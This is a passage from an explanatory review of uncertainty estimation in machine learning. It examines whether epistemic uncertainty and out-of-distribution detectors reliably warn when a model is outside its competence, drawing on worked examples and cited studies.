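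Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend working directly on the sources of uncertainty in a conversation. They separate uncertainty about the task, such as whether a user wants a summary or a critique, from uncertainty about missing context. Missing context is common, and they cite a finding that 56% of test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous. Better training can't supply this information, because only the user may have it. A chatbot can ask for it, but too many questions will exhaust the user's patience. If it doesn't ask, it must guess or give a long answer that covers every possibility. When uncertainty remains, they want the model to list the possible answers, explain why it can't choose between them and describe what would settle the matter.

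### Names for sources

Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, had already proposed a more detailed list of sources of uncertainty. They go through the steps a person takes from reading a prompt to writing a reply, and note where different people, or the same person on different occasions, might diverge. They then add the uncertainty that comes from building a model.

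| Stage | Sources of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Understanding the input | Ambiguity, complexity and errors in the input |
| Deciding what to say | How open-ended the task is, and the writer's perspective |
| Putting it into words | The choice between equivalent wordings, and errors in the output |
| Building the model | The design of the model, the estimates of its parameters, and inputs unlike the training data |

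They argue that where uncertainty comes from is separate from whether it can be reduced. For example, disagreement between annotators comes from the data, but clearer guidelines may reduce it. Their other example is weaker. They write that uncertainty about a model's parameters can't be reduced if nobody represents it, but more training data can improve the parameters even if nobody has measured their uncertainty.

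*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* uses a shorter list: input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and randomness in how the model samples its answers. This randomness depends on a setting called temperature. Suppose a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 69% and 31%. The entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.89 bits, although the model itself has not changed. Two studies that sample at different temperatures may therefore report different uncertainties for the same model and question.

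The two terms may still be worth keeping. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that they convey the rough purpose of an estimate and remain useful in training, especially for choosing which examples to label. They ask researchers who use the terms to define them and say what the estimate is for. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) describes a use outside training. It treats epistemic uncertainty as the amount a model's answers would improve with more solved examples in the prompt, and uses estimates of it to decide when collecting more examples is worthwhile.

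The two terms work well there because the question is fixed and the only decision is whether to get more examples. They work less well for a chatbot that can also ask the user for clarification, because "aleatoric" covers both the Civil War question, which the chatbot should just answer, and the question about the president, where it should ask. Using separate names for questions with several right answers and questions with missing context makes that choice clear. It does not make the sources of uncertainty easier to measure, though. None of the 16 estimators that Goloburda and colleagues tested handled all three cases reliably.

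## Whether epistemic uncertainty shows that a model is outside its competence

A model's domain of competence is the set of inputs on which its predictions are reliable enough for their use. The argument for using epistemic uncertainty (EU) as a warning that an input lies outside this domain has four premises:

1. Noise in the outcome does not by itself put an input outside a model's competence.
2. When an input is outside it, the training data leave more doubt about the right prediction.
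3. The estimate of EU rises with that doubt.
4. Models fail on unfamiliar inputs and succeed on familiar ones.

Most tests of EU check whether it rises on unfamiliar inputs, not whether the model's predictions on those inputs are wrong, so the argument needs the premise about unfamiliar inputs. If all the listed premises were true, high EU would be a warning and low EU would be reassuring. The premise about noise is largely right, but the others have exceptions that matter for safety.

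### Noise and avoidable error

Someone who gives each face of a fair die a probability of 1/6 has a total uncertainty (TU) of 2.58 bits before every roll, yet nobody with the same information could forecast better. An alarm based on TU would go off at every roll, but one based on epistemic uncertainty (EU) would not, because all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

Even with the best possible forecast for a fair die, a gambler who has to name the winning face will be wrong five times out of six, so whether the forecaster counts as competent depends on what the forecast is for. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting as well as possible from predicting well enough for a given use. It defines regret as a predictor's expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor, so the dice forecaster has no regret. On this account, mutual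 information and the other common measures of epistemic uncertainty are estimates of regret.

Whether a hospital judges a model by total loss or by regret can change which cases it should refer to a specialist. Suppose one patient's diagnosis has an expected loss of 0.4, made up of 0.3 noise and 0.1 regret, and a second patient's has an expected loss of 0.25, made up of 0.05 noise and 0.2 regret. If the hospital can refer only one of them, it should refer the first to minimize total loss on the cases it keeps, or the second to avoid errors that a better model would not make. Paplhám and colleagues prove that when a user limits both total loss and regret, the best way to rank cases is by a weighted sum of noise and regret, in which noise never gets more weight than regret.

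### A familiar input with a new rule

The observer in the coin example had seen 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. If someone now swaps the coin for an identical-looking two-headed one, the observer still forecasts 50% for heads, with an EU of about 0.00007 bits. After 100 heads in a row, the forecast has risen only to 50.5%, and EU has fallen by about 1%. All of the observer's candidate models assume a single, unchanging coin, so the extra 100 tosses only narrow the range of plausible biases.

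An observer who allowed for swaps would learn faster from those heads, but EU still could not jump at the moment of the swap, because any score that depends only on the input and the earlier data is the same for two coins that look the same. The observer can detect the swap from the outcomes, since a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

Changes of this kind are common in tabular data, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), because variables that affect the outcome are often missing. For example, people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts in two places because of unrecorded local conditions. If a model were trained in one place, the data on workers in the other would look no different from its training data. The paper contrasts this with computer vision, where people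 label the same picture consistently and the main change is in which pictures appear. Most of the evidence on EU as a warning comes from images, so it rarely includes this kind of failure.

### Kendall and Gal's tests

The claim that EU, but not aleatoric uncertainty (AU), rises on unfamiliar data goes back to tests that Kendall and Gal reported in 2017. They gave photographs of indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset to their distance network, which was trained on Make3D, and to their street-scene network, which was trained on the CamVid dataset. The table shows averages over all pixels, which are comparable only within a task because the two tasks use different units.

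| Training images | Test images | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| All of Make3D | Indoor scenes | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| All of CamVid | Indoor scenes | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The distance network's results match the claim. The street-scene network's average AU more than doubled on the indoor photographs, although Kendall and Gal concluded that AU does not increase on unfamiliar data. Its EU rose almost ninefold, so EU was still the clearer signal.

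The network trained on a quarter of Make3D had higher EU on familiar photographs than the network trained on all of Make3D had on unfamiliar indoor ones, so no single threshold could have separated familiar from unfamiliar photographs for both networks. Kendall and Gal did not report the networks' errors on the indoor scenes, so these tests link EU to unfamiliarity but don't show whether it predicts failure. They did compare uncertainty with error on familiar test images, where a network that modelled only AU identified the pixels it got wrong about as well as one that modelled only EU.

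### Agreement far from the data

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on disagreement between models can fall as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose two models use x, the amount by which a blood measurement exceeds a standard level, to predict whether a patient is ill. One gives a probability of illness of 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the other gives 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). All the patients in the training data had x between −2 and 2.

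At x = 1 the models give 73% and 88%, and EU is 0.026 bits. At x = 10 both give more than 99.99%, and EU is about 0.00002 bits. If a value of 10 occurs only when a laboratory has contaminated the sample, the measurement contains no information about the patient, so neither model's confidence is justified.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove a general result of this kind for classifiers built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If one input feature keeps growing, each network eventually behaves like a linear function of it. The class scores then grow without limit and the probabilities approach fixed values, so the entropy and mutual information of an ensemble do too. The proof assumes that the growing feature continues to affect every class's score.

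The fixed value can be high. If the second blood-test model had the opposite slope, the two probabilities would approach 1 and 0, and EU would approach its maximum of 1 bit. The theorem shows that EU stops responding to distance, which is weaker than Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion that such models cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. In their plots of a simple two-class problem, mutual information was lowest near the training data, as it should be. The result does not extend to models that predict numerical values. If two models predict x and 2x, their disagreement grows with distance, from 1 at x = 1 to 10 at x = 10.

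Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a different pattern in networks that process images or text (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023). They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches of objects, that differed from the training data by varying amounts. The more the inputs differed, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was roughly the best prediction a network could make without using its input. For a classifier, this constant is the share of each class in the training data.

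Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a poor match between unfamiliar inputs and the learned weights. This mismatch makes the signal shrink as it passes through the layers, so the output depends increasingly on constants that the network adds at each layer. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to mislead the network.

Aleatoric uncertainty could therefore be a better sign of unfamiliar data than epistemic uncertainty. If a training set is half cats and half dogs, every network in an ensemble may give each class about 50% for a very unfamiliar image. Total uncertainty is then about 1 bit, but because the networks agree, the entropy formulas class all of it as aleatoric. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict their own noise variance on handwritten digits and small photographs, much as Kendall and Gal had done, and found that the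 predicted variance rose as the test images became less familiar. Kendall and Gal's distance network, however, showed no such rise.

Kang and colleagues also used the pattern to make networks abstain on unfamiliar images without estimating EU. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignores its input should predict an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5, for each class. Abstaining has a higher reward, so a network that falls back on these constant predictions when an image is unfamiliar will abstain.

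### Unfamiliar inputs that a model handles well

A network trained on handwritten digits may also read typed ones correctly. If it does, a detector that flags typed digits as different from the training data is accurate, but using it to reject unsafe predictions would discard good ones.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging a monitor by whether it catches the model's wrong predictions. It calls the inputs on which a model fails "out-of-model-scope". *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and points out that classifiers usually make some mistakes even on their training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the idea to camera-based systems that help aircraft land.

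The two standards can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 30% of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would withhold all 100 predictions on them, although 70 are right. It would also let through the 45 errors on familiar inputs, which are 60% of all the errors. In experiments on standard datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that comparing monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that caught errors best.

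Unfamiliarity is still somewhat useful as a warning in this example, because the error rate is six times as high on the unfamiliar inputs. How useful it is depends on how the inputs differ from the training data. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "truck" will always mislabel a photograph of a dog, but it may well be right about a slightly blurred photograph of a cat.

### Distance and density

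Some methods measure unfamiliarity directly instead of relying on disagreement. A common version uses the features of a trained network, which are the numbers in its last layer before the output:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Find the average features of each class and how much they vary in each direction.
3. Measure how far a new image's features lie from the nearest class average, giving less weight to differences in directions where the training features vary widely.

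The result is the Mahalanobis distance. Density methods instead fit a probability distribution to the training features and flag images whose features have a low density under it. Both need only one network and one pass. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several such methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They can detect inputs that an ensemble misses. In the blood-test example, the ensemble's models agree in their predictions for a value of 10, but that value is far from the training range of −2 to 2.

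Distance in feature space is useful only if the network has learned features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it photographs of dogs. Nothing in the training had required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, so the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

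Irrelevant features can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images in networks trained on ImageNet, which raised the AUROC by an average of more than ten percentage points. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

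Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error no detector could avoid, by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with a very large network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect on difficult images. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have separated the two groups better.

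A low density can also be misleading when the fitted distribution is exactly right. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Inputs of −3 and 3 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a density method gives them the same score. But the ratio

density among unfamiliar inputs / density among familiar inputs

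is about 55 at 3 and only about 0.0003 at −3. The input of −3 is odd, but almost certainly familiar.

Paplhám and colleagues show that this ratio is the best possible score for separating the two groups, in that no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. In the example, it has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for density alone. But calculating it requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, and people who build detectors for such inputs usually don't know that.

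### What detectors measure

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. A detector should estimate whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data, but the usual methods measure how far the input's features are from the training features or how uncertain the model is about the input's label. An input can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

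Familiar images can have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores distinguished these photographs from images of classes the networks had not seen with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as certain about images of striped textures, absent from their training data, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and several test sets, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

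Measuring EU alone is supposed to filter out this kind of ambiguity. Li and colleagues reply that EU is still uncertainty about the label. As data accumulate, a Bayesian learner becomes certain of its model's parameters and EU vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. As the training set grew, the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a single network.

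The argument is sound for models whose parameters the data eventually determine, such as a single layer of weights, but not for every Bayesian learner. In Young's example with two regions, the data never determine what happens in the unseen region, so EU there stays at 1 bit. A learner that allowed for enough different possibilities outside its training data could therefore keep a high EU on unfamiliar inputs. Practical approximations may not do so, because ensembles can collapse onto one answer or share the same bias.

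*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) offers a partial remedy, without claiming to resolve the problem. Its credal sets widen when a new input's features differ from those of the training data, so its EU depends directly on how familiar the input is. This adds information that an ordinary ensemble leaves out, but it would not help with dogs that have the same features as cats.

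Li and colleagues' objection is serious for a safety alarm when EU stays low on inputs that the network gets wrong, such as a dog it labels as a cat. Low EU on typed digits that the network reads correctly is harmless, although it means that a change in the data went undetected.

Training a network to be uncertain can also reduce its competence. One method, outlier exposure, adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. Li and colleagues tested this method on small photographs. It improved detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than ten percentage points.

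They also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for everything else that had cups and skyscrapers as its training examples. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

### Different measures for different tasks

In 2025, Hofman and colleagues compared measures of uncertainty on three tasks and found that a different measure did best on each. To test out-of-distribution detection, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and checked whether epistemic uncertainty (EU) was higher on images from other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for ensembles, using three versions of EU based on different losses.

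| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Squared error | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information also performed best with dropout and with the Laplace approximation. Its lead over squared error was at most 0.013, so the choice between them hardly matters here, but its lead over zero-one loss was between 0.037 and 0.134. The zero-one measure of epistemic uncertainty ignores differences in confidence between models that agree on the most likely class, and Hofman and colleagues suggest that these differences help to detect unfamiliar images.

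These results support using mutual information for detection, but they do not show that EU works better than TU, because all three columns are versions of EU. Hofman and colleagues warn that the ranking may depend on how researchers choose the unfamiliar images, and cite Li and colleagues' criticism of the whole approach.

The second task was deciding which predictions to withhold. Hofman and colleagues prove that ranking cases by expected loss is best, so the right measure is total uncertainty, calculated with the loss the user cares about. The last task was choosing which examples to label, and epistemic uncertainty based on zero-one loss gave the most accurate models. Hofman and colleagues argue that a new label helps most when plausible models disagree about which class is most likely.

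Since no measure is best at every task, a method that detects unfamiliar images well may be poor at finding avoidable errors. Paplhám and colleagues tested this with 14 methods, using the share of annotators who chose each label as the true probabilities. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the methods' rankings by regret and by detection was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. On a collection of specialised image sets, including microscopy and plankton, the median correlation was 0.21. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, for guessing people's ages from photographs.

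They measured regret only on familiar kinds of image, so the results do not show which methods best predict failures on unfamiliar ones. But the results do show that a high detection score is weak evidence that a method can find avoidable errors. Mucsányi and colleagues' best detector of corrupted photographs was similarly specialised, since its scores were unrelated to how much annotators disagreed.

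### Ranking inputs and certifying predictions

A ranking is enough for choosing which scans an expert should check, but a hospital that acts on the rest unchecked also needs to know how often the model will be wrong about them. The evidence supports using EU for the ranking, at least on inputs like those in the tests, where mutual information did much better than chance, but not treating a low EU as a guarantee that a prediction is safe.

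Scores can rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones fairly well and still offer no good threshold for separating them. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread and the AUROC is 0.87, a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images also flags about half of the familiar ones, and a threshold that flags only 5% of familiar images misses about half of the unfamiliar ones.

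The problem is worse when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Hofman and colleagues tested detection with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images in their 2026 benchmark. If only 100 of a hospital's 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, the threshold that catches 95 of them will also flag about 5,200 familiar scans.

Nobody can know in advance that the 95% will hold for the next kind of unfamiliar input. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that engineers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate and compare detectors on particular datasets, but they can't measure an absolute detection rate because they have no representative sample of everything outside a model's intended scope. *Not Just How Much, But Where* presents its own detection tests as comparisons between measures, not as evidence that any measure is reliable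 in general.

Simple checks on the scope of use are easier to quantify. The 2022 paper considers a vehicle component designed for use in Germany. If half of all uses outside its scope occur because the vehicle has left the country, and a location check catches 99% of those, the check catches at least 49.5% of all uses outside the scope. The calculation depends on an estimate of how often vehicles leave Germany, which engineers can base on data and expert judgement.

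Labelled cases can also support a guarantee for a defined group of inputs. Suppose a hospital picks 299 scans at random from those with an EU below its threshold, has experts diagnose them, and finds that the model was right every time. If the true error rate were 1% or more, there would be at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake in such a sample, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This confidence comes from the experts' labels and would be equally justified if the threshold used some other score. Like the split measured from pairs of labels, it holds only for the population the hospital sampled. For a new group of patients, EU may help the hospital decide which scans an expert should look at first, but the hospital would still need to check a new sample to have the same guarantee for the scans with low EU.
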